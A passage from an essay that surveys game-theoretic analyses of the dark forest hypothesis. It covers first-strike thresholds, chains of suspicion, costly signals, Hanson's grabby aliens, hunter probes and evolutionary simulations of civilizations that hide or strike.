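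To go unpunished, the attacker has to find every important target, hit it hard enough, permanently end the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, and the four are independent, its chance of succeeding at all of them is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 per cent. That leaves an 18.5 per cent chance of a counterattack, which rises to 34 per cent if the attacker is only 90 per cent sure of each. Independence is close to the worst case, however. Good intelligence would help with several of these tasks at once, and if all four always succeeded or failed together, 95 per cent confidence would leave only a 5 per cent chance of a counterattack.

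Korhonen uses nuclear strategy to judge whether such odds would deter a civilization from attacking. One estimate held that the ability to destroy any ten cities would deter either the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities contain about 8 per cent of the population, so a civilization might be deterred by an expected loss of between 1 and 10 per cent of everything it has. An 18.5 per cent chance of losing its home planet is above that range.

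A civilization may also be stronger than it looks. The captain of a sixteenth-century war galleon who saw sailing boats off a modern beach resort might conclude that the locals were no match for him. An advanced civilization could even build a fake primitive one as bait to find out who attacks. Korhonen considers it fairly safe to send messages into space because a suspicious listener has to allow for such a trap.

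All of this concerns the danger of attacking, but the danger of waiting matters just as much. A civilization that expected to be dead within a century if it did nothing might accept an 18.5 per cent risk.

### Contact without a shared language

The danger of waiting depends on what the other side intends, and asking may not help. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) point out in *A Game of Stars* that people who want to send messages to aliens usually assume we could decode and translate a reply. The paper's subtitle mentions radical translation, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's term for translating a language that has no known connection with one's own. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at the animal won't settle which, and two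 civilizations that exchange only radio signals can't point at things.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, describe two civilizations that have made contact, do not understand each other, and may each be able to build a weapon that would destroy the other. Either may then attack out of the fear that Hobbes and Schelling described. Because of this Hobbesian trap, contact could endanger humanity's existence. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, later argued that the existence of many unseen civilizations might prevent the trap.

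Schelling's payoffs for surprise attack illustrate how a shared language could change the outcome. With those payoffs, striking is better when the chance that the other side will strike is above one half. Suppose each side starts by putting that chance at 0.6. Two civilizations that can't talk will keep that estimate, and both will strike, because holding back is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2. If a conversation lowered the estimate to 0.2, holding back would be worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, so both would hold back.

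Minsky's aliens, who share our ideas of number, cause and trade, might quite quickly learn to say "we will not attack", but we still wouldn't know whether to believe them. In the same game, a side that means to strike also does better if the other holds back, so it too has a reason to promise peace.

### A rival that is catching up

Kuusela and Roy turned the argument into a simulation with two civilizations. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A more advanced civilization can see and attack over greater distances, and one above about 0.96 can reach the whole universe. At each step, one of the two, chosen at random, can attack, hide (which makes its technology look weaker than it is) or do nothing. An attack always succeeds if the attacker is stronger and within range, and the victim has to start again from the beginning.

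A civilization that loses everything in this way gets −1, and hiding may also lower its payoff. The payoff for launching an attack ranged from −0.2 to 0.1 across runs. A negative payoff mostly represents moral reluctance, because Kuusela and Roy think that an advanced civilization could build the weapons with few resources. When the payoff was above zero, about half of all actions were attacks, since the stronger side attacked whenever its turn came. About a quarter of actions were attacks when the payoff was exactly zero, and very few were when it was negative.

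Kuusela and Roy conclude that selfish civilizations always create a warlike universe. By "selfish" they mean only that attacking carries no penalty for the attacker. But their model also assumes that attacks arrive instantly and that a stronger attacker never fails or faces revenge. This leaves out everything that worried Korhonen. If there were an 18.5 per cent chance of a counterattack, as Korhonen estimated, and it was always fatal, even a selfish civilization would face an average penalty of 0.185 for attacking. In the simulation, a penalty of 0.1 was enough to stop nearly all attacks. So fear of a counterattack could restrain a civilization that has no moral objection to attacking.

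The more revealing runs concern a strong civilization with a weaker neighbour that may soon overtake it. At the first level of reasoning, the strong one assumes that its neighbour acts at random. At the second, it assumes that the neighbour also thinks about its choices, but in turn treats the strong one as random. These are the strong civilization's choices:

| | Neighbour assumed to act at random | Neighbour assumed to reason |
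|---|---|---|
| **Attacking costs neither side anything** | Always attacks | Always attacks |
| **Attacking costs each side 0.1, and both know it** | Attacks more often the surer it is that the neighbour will overtake it | Never attacks |
| **Attacking costs each side 0.1, but each thinks it may cost the other nothing** | Not tested | Attacks in up to 23 per cent of runs |

In the middle row, the strong civilization does not attack if it thinks harder about its neighbour. A neighbour that acts at random might attack for no reason once it is stronger, but the strong civilization can see that a neighbour that reasons would have no motive. Such a neighbour would lose 0.1 by attacking a civilization that could no longer threaten it.

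In the third row, each civilization has the same reluctance as before but thinks there is an even chance that the other has none. The strong one again sometimes attacks first when it is fairly sure of being overtaken, though the figure of 23 per cent is uncertain, with a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points. The change in the weaker civilization's behaviour is clearer. It hides between 31 and 50 per cent of the time, compared with at most 8 per cent when both sides know each other's costs.

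These results support the first link in Liu's chain of suspicion, since doubt about a stranger's values can lead a reluctant civilization to attack. They don't support the idea that each further layer of "he thinks I think" makes things worse. Kuusela and Roy tested only two levels, and moving to the higher level removed the attacks unless the other side's values were in real doubt.

### One trilogy, several games

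The novels contain more than one kind of encounter. In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau (2026) analyse several games as foundations for Liu's cosmic sociology, including a survival game, a deterrence game, a first contact game and a big bang game. These situations are worth separating because the same wish to survive leads to different choices in each.

In the trilogy, whether striking first is rational depends on the situation. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the crews in the Battle of Darkness get 0 each if they all hold back, while a crew that strikes has some chance of getting 1. Under Luo Ji's deterrence, both sides get 1 as long as neither acts, and an attack that provokes the broadcast brings both close to 0. When civilizations decide whether to return their matter at the end of the universe, attacking would not help any of them.

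Luo Ji's hunters are in a different situation because they have only just found each other and have neither an agreed threat nor a shared fuel supply. Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* works out when such strangers should shoot.

### What the two axioms leave out

Ou shows that Luo Ji's two axioms are not enough to make conflict inevitable by describing universes where both are true and peace is still possible. In one, civilizations can reliably check each other's intentions. If each can see that the other won't strike, waiting is better than striking, and neither has a reason to hide.

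In another, a powerful authority punishes aggressors. Let *q* be the chance that a strike destroys its target. Ou assumes that a target which survives will strike back with the same chance of success. If *q* is 0.7, an attacker fails 30 per cent of the time and dies in 70 per cent of those cases, so its risk of death is 21 per cent. Waiting for an enemy that is certain to strike carries a 70 per cent risk. The authority would have to add 49 percentage points to the attacker's risk to make the two equal. An authority that destroys aggressors half the time would therefore be enough to keep the peace here, because attacking would be riskier than waiting, whatever the other side did.

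Peace is also possible where defences always stop a strike, since even an attack that takes few resources is then wasted. Frequent meetings between civilizations can make peace possible too. Under the scoring in Axelrod's tournaments, a player that defects against an opponent that never forgives gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3), then loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperating is worthwhile as long as each round matters at least half as much as the one before it.

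This last case lets us estimate how far apart two civilizations can be and still cooperate. If a civilization cares 1 per cent less about each further year, it gives an event about 69 years away half the weight of one today. In that time, a message can travel about 35 light years and an answer can return. A more patient civilization, which cares only 0.1 per cent less about each further year, could cooperate across almost 350 light years. So the distances in Liu's trilogy are an obstacle to trust only if the civilizations are also impatient. However, the calculation assumes that the victim of a betrayal survives to punish it.

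To rule out all these peaceful universes, Ou adds five conditions to the axioms:

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| No authority can enforce agreements | Civilizations could sign treaties and rely on them |
| Nobody can verify what a stranger intends | Peaceful civilizations could recognise one another |
| Messages travel no faster than light | Regular dealings could make restraint worthwhile |
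| Technology can leap ahead while a civilization is still checking on a stranger | A weak stranger would stay weak long enough to watch |
| A first strike can improve the attacker's chance of survival | Attacking would be pointless |

Luo Ji mentions most of these but presents them as explanations of his axioms, even though his conclusion depends mostly on them. Ou's calculations don't use the axiom about limited matter.

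### When striking beats waiting

When two civilizations meet, each faces some chance that the other will attack whatever happens. Ou calls this chance the base threat. It includes civilizations that are hostile now and those that may become deadly before anyone can check. If 5 per cent are hostile and 5 per cent of the rest will become able to destroy their neighbour, the base threat is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or just under 10 per cent. This assumes that every civilization that becomes able to destroy its neighbour will do so. Ou acknowledges the added assumption, which favours Luo Ji's conclusion by building part of it into the starting figure.

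Let *r* be the chance that the other side will strike for any reason, *M* the loss from extinction and *K* the cost of launching a strike. A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike works, so its expected loss is *rqM*. A civilization that strikes pays *K*, and dies if its own strike fails and the reply works, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Striking is better when

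*rqM* > (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*,

and dividing both sides by *qM* gives

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

So a civilization should strike when the chance of being struck is greater than the chance that its own strike would fail, plus a margin for the resources the strike would use.

A tiny risk of extinction does not by itself justify a strike, however terrible extinction would be. In the formula, the cost *K* matters less and less as *M* grows, but the threshold never falls below 1 − *q*, because a failed strike can also lead to extinction. Russell's coffee robot pressed its button at the slightest risk because the button always worked and nobody could hit back.

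Take strikes that work 70 per cent of the time, a base threat of 10 per cent and a negligible cost. The threshold is then 0.3. The risk of death depends on what a civilization expects from the nine strangers in ten who are not a threat to begin with:

| | None of them strikes | Half of them strike | All of them strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 7% | 38.5% | 70% |
| **Strike** | 21% | 21% | 21% |

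Waiting is three times as safe as striking if the others hold back, but striking is more than three times as safe as waiting if they all strike. Restraint and striking are therefore both equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and restraint is better for everyone. But striking is risk-dominant, because it is the better choice when the others are as likely to strike as to hold back (middle column). Striking is risk-dominant whenever *q* is greater than (1 − base threat)/2, which is 0.45 here. It becomes the better choice once a civilization expects more than about 22 per cent of the otherwise harmless strangers to strike.

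The answer depends heavily on how reliable the weapons are. If strikes work only 40 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 0.6, and restraint is the safer choice at even odds. At 95 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.05, so the base threat alone is enough to make everyone strike, and restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

Two civilizations may settle on striking even where restraint is possible. Ou uses a method that the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published in 1993, in which each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how well strikes work. Acharya and Ramsay's countries stopped cooperating for a similar reason, but Ou's civilizations strike if their estimate is above 0.45 and wait if it is below. If strikes work 70 per cent of the time and the errors are small, they would strike. Ou checked these results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so they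 follow from the assumptions.

One of those assumptions favours the attacker. In the table, a civilization that strikes faces a 21 per cent risk of death even if the other side is striking too, as though both could land the first blow. If luck decides who hits first instead, a civilization that strikes when everyone else does has a 45.5 per cent risk, halfway between 21 and 70, and the threshold for striking rises from 0.3 to about 0.46. Striking is still risk-dominant with these numbers, but it would not be if strikes worked less than about 62 per cent of the time. In Ou's version, that limit is 45 per cent.

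The formula also assumes that the two civilizations have found each other. A civilization that hasn't noticed you can't strike you, which lowers *r* and makes waiting safer, at least for now.

### Where the chain of suspicion stops

Luo Ji says that suspicion between civilizations feeds on itself. We can put this into numbers if we assume that a peaceful civilization's chance of attacking out of fear equals the chance it sees of being attacked. Suppose a stranger has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. If it is peaceful, it sees the same 10 per cent threat in you, so it has a 10 per cent chance of attacking out of fear. The total chance of an attack is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Each side can work this out, so the fear rises to 19 per cent, which raises the chance of an attack to 27 per cent, then 34, and so on. After twenty rounds it is almost 90 per cent, and it keeps climbing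 towards certainty however small the first figure was.

A civilization attacks only when its fear of being attacked exceeds a threshold, so it is a mistake to treat a 10 per cent fear as a 10 per cent chance of attacking. If every peaceful civilization has a threshold of 30 per cent, none of them attacks at 10 per cent, so they add nothing to the threat. The chance of an attack stays at 10 per cent however many rounds of reasoning the two sides go through. If the base threat were 35 per cent, every peaceful civilization would be over its threshold from the start and would strike, and more rounds would again make no difference.

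The chain can also stop partway. Suppose a nervous third of the peaceful civilizations strike at any fear above 0.05, while the others strike only above 0.5. With a base threat of 0.1, the nervous third attack, which raises the chance of an attack to 0.4. That is below the others' threshold, so it stays there. Luo Ji's endless climb requires civilizations with thresholds all the way up the scale, including some that would attack at almost no fear.

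Ou made this mistake too, claiming in the first version, published in April 2026, that any threat at all would drive suspicion to certainty. Ou withdrew the claim in a September revision, and the corrected result agrees with Schelling's. What strangers believe about each other can still determine whether there is peace or war, since both are equilibria over a wide range. The danger comes from not knowing which the other side expects, and counting further layers of doubt doesn't remove it or make it worse.

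### Hiding needs much less than striking

Staying silent is a separate choice from striking first, and the argument for it is stronger. Broadcasting makes a civilization more likely to be found, and being found makes it more likely to be destroyed. Ou multiplies these two increases to get the extra risk of extinction. Hiding is better if that risk, multiplied by the loss from extinction, is greater than the benefits of contact plus the burden of staying hidden.

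Suppose broadcasting raises the chance of discovery only from 1 to 2 per cent. Suppose also that peaceful civilizations never attack, that the hostile tenth do, and that hostile strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time. A discovered civilization then has a 7 per cent risk of destruction, and an undiscovered one has none. The extra risk from broadcasting is 0.01 × 0.07, or 7 in 10,000. Hiding is still the better choice if extinction is more than about 1,400 times as bad as losing the benefits of contact and spending resources on hiding.

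This argument assumes that some civilizations are hostile, that hiding works, and that there is a great deal to lose. It doesn't require a chain of suspicion, strikes that usually succeed, or even a second frightened civilization. A universe could therefore be silent even if nearly every civilization in it would leave a stranger alone, and Luo Ji would be wrong to attack in such a universe, although he would be right to keep quiet.

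Hiding is always best only if nothing can make up for even a small risk of extinction, as Ye's first axiom implies. *The Game of Active Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* counts both gains and losses and reaches a more moderate conclusion. In its model, some civilizations want to talk and others want to exploit us, and the best policy is to broadcast some of the time. The ideal frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the risk, so if the risk doubles, one should broadcast about half as often. That frequency may be extremely low, but there are so many stars to address that the model still supports sending messages.

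### Is the forest really dark?

The economics writer Noah Smith objects to both halves of the theory. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024), he finds the advice to fear a murderous civilization sensible, but distinguishes it from the claim that any rational civilization should become murderous. The same distinction appears in Ou's results.

His main objection is that civilizations are not naturally hidden. Space is mostly transparent, and astronomers already study planets around other stars. A telescope that used the Sun's gravity as a lens might one day show oceans and mountains on those planets. Smith estimates that seeing an object one centimetre across from 10 light years away would take a set of telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit, but a civilization's largest structures would be much easier to spot. Powerful aliens could therefore search every star and destroy whoever they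 found without waiting for a radio message, yet in the novel, humans go unharmed until one of them sends a message.

This is a serious problem for hiding. If a good telescope finds quiet civilizations as easily as noisy ones, broadcasting adds no risk, and the argument for silence fails. Korhonen's question about why humans are still here also weakens the case for hiding, because Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. Perhaps nobody is looking, or those who look don't attack planets merely for having life. An attacker that waits for signs of technology would have had only a century or two to notice ours, and one more than a few hundred light years away could not have noticed it yet.

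But even if all civilizations can see each other, each must still decide whether to strike, which is the situation Ou's formula describes. If strikes usually succeed, a transparent universe could be more dangerous than a dark one, because civilizations could no longer protect themselves by staying quiet.

Smith also asks who would attack if every civilization is hiding. A civilization that builds nothing others could see may have no weapon that can destroy a star. Liu's answer is technology that nobody can trace, such as Singer's foil. Without it, civilizations strong enough to attack would be the easiest to see, so the most frightened ones would be the least able to attack. That would make attackers rarer, though a few would be enough to keep others silent.

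Smith says that the dark forest doesn't look like a robust equilibrium, and the models largely support this. Restraint is also an equilibrium as long as the base threat is no higher than the chance that a strike fails, and a small change in the weapons can change which choice is safer. But "absurd" is too strong. Where strikes require few resources and usually work, a civilization surrounded by others that strike would be foolish to wait, and one that doesn't know what to expect also has a good reason not to wait.

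### Goodwill at a price

The cosmic safety notice in *Death's End* is a costly signal. Ou's other examples are irreversible disarmament, gifts of resources and shared technology. Such a signal works if a peaceful sender loses no more by sending it than it gains from the other side's trust, while a hostile sender would lose at least as much as it gained.

Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to both a peaceful civilization and a hostile one. If the peaceful one would lose 6 by destroying its long-range weapons and the hostile one would lose 12, only the peaceful one will do it, and observers can tell which kind it is. If the hostile one would lose only 8, it will destroy its weapons too, win the other's trust and perhaps build new weapons later. Observers then learn nothing from the disarmament. A hostile civilization may also value trust more highly, because a trusting neighbour is easier to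 attack. If trust is worth 15 to it, a loss of 12 no longer deters it from disarming.

So the best signals require the sender to give up what a hostile civilization most wants. Giving away metal is about the same sacrifice for everyone, but giving up the ability ever to leave home is a far greater loss for a conqueror than for a civilization with no plans to leave. The safety notice is this kind of signal because it would seal its senders in permanently.

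Most other signals work less well in Liu's universe. Disarmament works as a signal only if neighbours can verify it, and from many light years away they may not be able to tell a destroyed weapon from a hidden one. Disarming also makes a civilization easier to destroy if the neighbour turns out to be hostile, and sharing technology may cause the leap in the neighbour's abilities that the civilization feared.

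A signal about intentions also does not address the risk of a technological explosion. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of strangers were hostile and 5 per cent of the rest were going to become dangerous later. A perfect signal of present goodwill would lower the base threat only from just under 10 per cent to 5 per cent. That would restore restraint as an equilibrium if strikes worked 92 per cent of the time, when the threshold is 8 per cent, but not if they worked 97 per cent of the time. The safety notice would deal with both present hostility and later danger.

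The signal also creates a problem for civilizations that prefer to stay quiet. If every peaceful civilization sends it and no hostile one does, any civilization that stays silent must be hostile. A quiet civilization that others have already found would have to spend resources on the signal or risk being taken for an enemy. One that nobody has found would reveal its position by sending it.

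## When others may be watching: many civilizations and selection among them (2021 to 2026)

Most calculations for two civilizations leave out nearby civilizations that might punish an attacker or rescue its victim. Having many civilizations also makes selection possible, because some will outlast or outgrow the rest. The economist Robin Hanson used selection to predict that advanced aliens will do nearly the opposite of hiding.

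### A race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagined settlers spreading from star to star. Each colony grows and then launches small ships, and the first ship to reach an empty star keeps it. Suppose a patient group waits 1,000 years at each star before launching and a hasty group waits 200, and both send ships ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light. Each step takes the patient group 1,100 years and the hasty group 300. After 100,000 years the patient group has spread about 900 light years from home and the hasty group about 3,300. The hasty group then holds all the settled stars beyond about 900 light years, even if nearly all the original settlers were patient.

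Hanson concluded that the settlers at the front must eventually move at the highest average speed they can keep up. At that speed they have no growth to spare, and on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. If more survived, some settlers could trade part of that growth for speed and pull ahead. The same pressure affects the design of the seeds. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive a journey, one in a million would survive if the seeds were twice as tough, and one in a thousand if they were four times as tough.

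The argument requires settlers with varied preferences, colonies free to act on them, and many generations. *Space races* points out that a civilization that makes a few very long jumps goes through few generations, so selection has less chance to change it. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate, because selection predicts behaviour best when competitors don't act together. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that regions would race only at their borders and might leave their interiors almost untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted this would last very long.

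Astronomers had already used selection to predict peaceful aliens. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent powerful weapons, so those that live long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to conquer it. But if even one civilization in a thousand survives and still wants to grow, it can settle most of the stars. The two arguments are compatible, since most civilizations that survive at home could be peaceful even if the few that expand reach new stars first.

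### Grabby aliens

In 1998 Hanson expected the regions behind the frontier to be quiet, because almost everyone would have left or be hurrying to catch up. He later worked out what would follow if settlers stayed and visibly changed the places they took. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call a civilization loud if it expands fast, lasts long and makes visible changes, and quiet if it fails to do any of these. They call the loud civilizations in their model "grabby".

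They built the model to explain why humans appeared so early. Suppose life has to get through six very unlikely steps to reach our level. The chance of completing all six rises with the sixth power of the time available, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. If planets can stay habitable for over a trillion years, more than 99 per cent of civilizations should arise later than ours.

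Grabby civilizations could explain this by imposing a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can evolve in unclaimed space, so any civilization that sees an empty sky must have evolved early. This explanation works even if life can begin in many different ways. Other explanations usually assume that planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable.

The model has three unknowns. Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps from the timing of events in Earth's history, and how often grabby civilizations arise by treating our own date as typical of when one might begin. They inferred the speed of expansion from the absence of visible alien regions in the sky.

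This last inference follows from how little warning a fast-expanding civilization gives. If one starts a billion light years away and expands at 90 per cent of the speed of light, its settlers arrive here about 110 million years after its first light does (ignoring the expansion of the universe). Anyone here could see it coming only during that interval. At a tenth of the speed of light, the interval would be nine billion years, and we would probably see several such regions now.

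Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and expand at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. These are large conclusions to draw from the history of one planet and the lack of any visible sign of other civilizations. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that a universe divided into full and empty regions fits poorly with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere. It adds that astronomers could test the idea by searching distant galaxies.

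### Why hiding and loud expansion cannot both be universal

Luo Ji and Hanson both use competition to explain why we see no other civilizations. In Luo Ji's dark forest everyone is hiding, whereas Hanson argues that the loud civilizations haven't reached us yet. But a civilization can't stay hidden while it visibly transforms thousands of galaxies, so survival pressure can't produce both kinds of behavior everywhere.

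Loud civilizations can fill the universe even if almost every other civilization stays quiet, so a silent universe requires all of them, or very nearly all, to stay quiet. Hanson and colleagues calculated how rarely quiet civilizations must become loud for quiet ones to be common. If we expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one quiet civilization in 10,000 can become loud. If we expect one to be active today, the limit is about one in ten million, assuming quiet civilizations last a million years. Expecting a thousand active today lowers the limit to about one in ten billion.

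Luo Ji supposes that there are about as many civilizations as visible stars, so he has to explain what stops practically all of them from expanding. He proposes that hunters kill the ones that show themselves. Hanson and colleagues rule this out in their model by assuming that quiet civilizations don't stop others from becoming loud.

Selection could also favour hiding. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) suggested that if conspicuous species tend to attract attackers, the typical survivor will be inconspicuous, perhaps only because it lacked the intelligence or interest to advertise itself. But he noted that when a conspicuous planet falls silent, distant observers may guess that someone has taken it, which exposes the attacker to attack. If fear of this deters every attacker, the conspicuous planet is safe.

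A law that noise always brings death would thus undermine itself. Kent instead expected a mixture, in which some species attack anything conspicuous, some watch for attackers, and some stay put. The hawk–dove game also produces a mixture. Kent also suggested that a species in hiding may destroy a noisy neighbour, even one it doesn't fear, to stop it drawing attention to the area.

Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *On Berserkers* that Kent had collected fragments of strategy without showing that they could form a consistent equilibrium. He also thought that Kent overestimated the value of inhabited planets, and that attackers would care about them mainly because their inhabitants might compete for everything else nearby.

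A civilization might both hide and expand if it could spread without changing how its territory looks. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) separates expansion from visibility in this way. It cites an infrared survey that found no obvious cases of galaxies where someone had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. That is evidence against highly visible civilizations that fill whole galaxies, but the survey could have missed quiet ones. If expansion is quiet, only Hanson's assumption about visibility has to be dropped.

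### Could hunters arrive in time?

Hunters are the obvious candidate for stopping all other civilizations. In *Hunters in the dark*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) used game theory to analyse a "deadly probes" scenario, in which the hunters are machines. Such hunters can keep the sky empty only if they reach every young civilization before it sends out ships.

Suppose a civilization takes 300 years to get from its first radio signals to its first starships. If a hunter is *d* light years away and its weapons travel at half the speed of light, the signals take *d* years to reach the hunter and the weapons take 2*d* years to reach the planet. The weapons arrive in time only if *d* is less than 100. The disc of our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and roughly 1,000 thick, so covering it would take nearly two million hunting posts, even if their ranges fitted together without overlapping.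 To suppress everyone this way, hunters must first have spread through the whole galaxy without attracting attention, as an early and quiet version of Hanson's settlers.

The hunters also have to succeed almost every time. If each young civilization has one chance in a thousand of slipping past and 10,000 of them arise, the chance that the hunters catch them all is about one in 22,000. Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021) quotes a study of machines that hunt other machines, which found that "significant quantities of prey probes can persist throughout the Galaxy". Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence either way, because on these assumptions a hunter more than about 40 light years away could not have arrived yet.

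### What one neighbour suggests about the rest

Discovering a civilization nearby would make it much more likely that civilizations are common, and that many of them had been close enough to attack us and hadn't. Suppose astronomers find one among the nearest thousand stars. The chance of such a find is about 0.1 per cent if one star in a million has a civilization, but 63 per cent if one star in a thousand does.

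Jebari and Asker argue for restraint. As Dam (2026) summarises their argument in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, one neighbour implies many unseen civilizations, and these imply "a mechanism that prevents ETI from attacking us" (ETI means extraterrestrial intelligence). If that mechanism also restrains the neighbour, we don't need to attack it first. The neighbour can reason the same way about us, and if each side thinks the other is unlikely to attack, both avoid the Hobbesian trap.

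The argument depends on the mechanism, which they do not specify. If watchful civilizations punish attackers, both sides should indeed feel safer. But if the others have left us alone only because they haven't noticed us, the protection ends when someone does, and the neighbour we have just found may be able to. The evidence is also a problem, because any civilization able to ask why nobody has destroyed it must have survived so far.

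As with the star in Luo Ji's test, an exposed planet may well be destroyed even if each civilization almost never attacks. Dam reports that Navarro and Pereau apply the volunteer's dilemma to this case, a game in which everyone benefits if somebody does an unpleasant job, but each would prefer someone else to do it. Suppose that every hunter gains 10 if an exposed planet is destroyed, whoever fires, and that each hunter who fires loses 1. Suppose also that the hunters choose at random, all with the same odds. In equilibrium, each of two hunters fires 90 per cent of the time, and the planet faces at least one shot 99 per cent of the time. With a hundred hunters, each fires only about 2 per cent of the time, but the planet still faces at least one shot about 90 per cent of the time.

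### Deciding without knowing who else is there

Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first and found that ten assume a known set of players. But a civilization cannot be sure it has found every other civilization nearby, so Dam modelled one that may have unseen neighbours. It wants to survive as long as possible, and it can strike the neighbour it knows about, collaborate with it or do neither. Dam asked how far the answer from the two-player game still holds when an unseen civilization may attack, offer help or strike the known neighbour.

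In Dam's example, a neighbour will certainly attack in every round after the first. A civilization that nobody attacks has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round. The neighbour's attacks kill 99 per cent of the time, and the civilization's own strikes kill 90 per cent of the time. Over three rounds, a civilization that strikes from the start is alive at the start of 2.63 rounds on average, compared with 1.91 if it takes no action.

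Now suppose an unseen watcher destroys the aggressor in the first round, whatever the civilization does. The watcher then kills the civilization if it has struck and protects it almost perfectly if it hasn't. Striking yields about 1.9 rounds and doing neither about 2.8, so striking is behind by 0.9. If *w* is the chance of such a watcher, striking is still better on average when

0.722(1 − *w*) > 0.9*w*,

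that is, when *w* is below 0.445. Dam proved that no unseen party can weaken the case for striking more than this. As long as the civilization puts the chance that somebody unseen will act at or below 0.445, it can rely on the two-sided answer, whatever else it believes about the others. Above that threshold, at least one possible belief about them favours another choice.

The threshold falls to 0.398 over six later rounds and 0.039 over two hundred. In this example, a civilization without enemies or helpers survives only about ten rounds on average, which limits what it can gain by removing an aggressor. But a protector could keep it alive through all two hundred rounds, so the possible loss from offending one keeps growing with the number of rounds.

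Without further assumptions, the threshold is below one half for every course, including collaboration and doing neither. It rises if the civilization can rule out certain possibilities. If no unseen party would ever help, the three thresholds for the aggressor become 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474, so the steep fall to 0.039 comes entirely from the possibility of help. The threshold also rises if unseen parties are too far away to respond quickly. Over six later rounds, it rises from 0.398 to 0.525 if no reply from an unseen party can take effect before the third later round, and to 0.768 if none can before the fifth. But a civilization can't be certain that it hasn't missed someone closer.

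Dam's results show that advice based only on facts about the neighbour depends on a limit to the chance that someone else will act. They don't show that striking is wrong, that another course is right, or that a watcher is likely. They also don't apply to an agent that knows every course but one would destroy it. The crews in the Battle of Darkness believed they were in roughly this position, since they expected to die if they waited.

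Luo Ji's hunters can't easily meet the condition, because in his theory the galaxy is full of civilizations that act when they notice something. He assumes that attacks are untraceable. If they aren't, a hunter has to consider what others will do to someone who shoots. For this reason, Yu (2015), one of the sixteen treatments, proposed a revised rule under which civilizations hide but don't try to eliminate those they find.

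Watchers don't always make restraint safer, though. In another of Dam's examples, the neighbour is harmless, but a strong hunter that the civilization has not observed has one shot. If the civilization strikes the neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak hunter, which attacks first and kills 10 per cent of the time. Because the civilization may already be dead, the value of the strong hunter's shot at it falls from 0.891 to 0.803. That is less than the 0.847 the strong hunter can get from another target, so it shoots elsewhere. The civilization can expect to begin 4.87 of seven rounds if it strikes and 1.97 if it neither strikes nor reveals itself.

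### When civilizations inherit their behaviour

In Ou's two-player theorem, striking is the safer choice at even odds when weapons usually work. *Dark Forest Theory* describes two small universes that Ou simulated to test whether this would hold among many civilizations. In the first, civilizations inherit whether to broadcast and whether to strike anyone they find, without any reasoning, and selection determines which habits spread.

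The simulated universe holds a hundred civilizations. In the standard version, a tenth of them are hostile and strike whatever they find, regardless of their inherited habits. Strikes travel at the speed of light and succeed 70 per cent of the time. Victims that survive strike back, and other civilizations may notice the attacker. When a civilization dies, the offspring of a survivor replaces it, and each inherited habit has a 2 per cent chance of changing. Ou ran each setting twelve times for 3,000 steps.

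Hiding spread in every standard run, and the share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to at most 5 per cent. But the share that strike also fell, to at most 2 per cent, although the theorem makes striking the safer choice with these numbers. Two civilizations rarely find each other at the same time, so a striker mostly kills civilizations that didn't know it was there. The danger it brings on itself outweighs the rare threat it removes.

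Striking survived only under extreme conditions. In twelve runs, 30 per cent of civilizations were hostile, strikes worked 95 per cent of the time, and no bystander could see them. Eleven of these runs ended with strikers making up between 15 and 85 per cent of the other civilizations, and strikers were a majority in four of the twelve. When nobody was hostile and peaceful contact brought enough benefit, most civilizations kept broadcasting.

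Two of the model's assumptions matter for the claim about all intelligent species: a birth follows every death, so the population never shrinks, and newcomers copy the survivors. Real civilizations on different planets would not inherit their habits from each other. The spread of hiding in the model shows that selection can favour it, but the resulting similarity comes from common descent, not convergence.

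### When civilizations reason and grow

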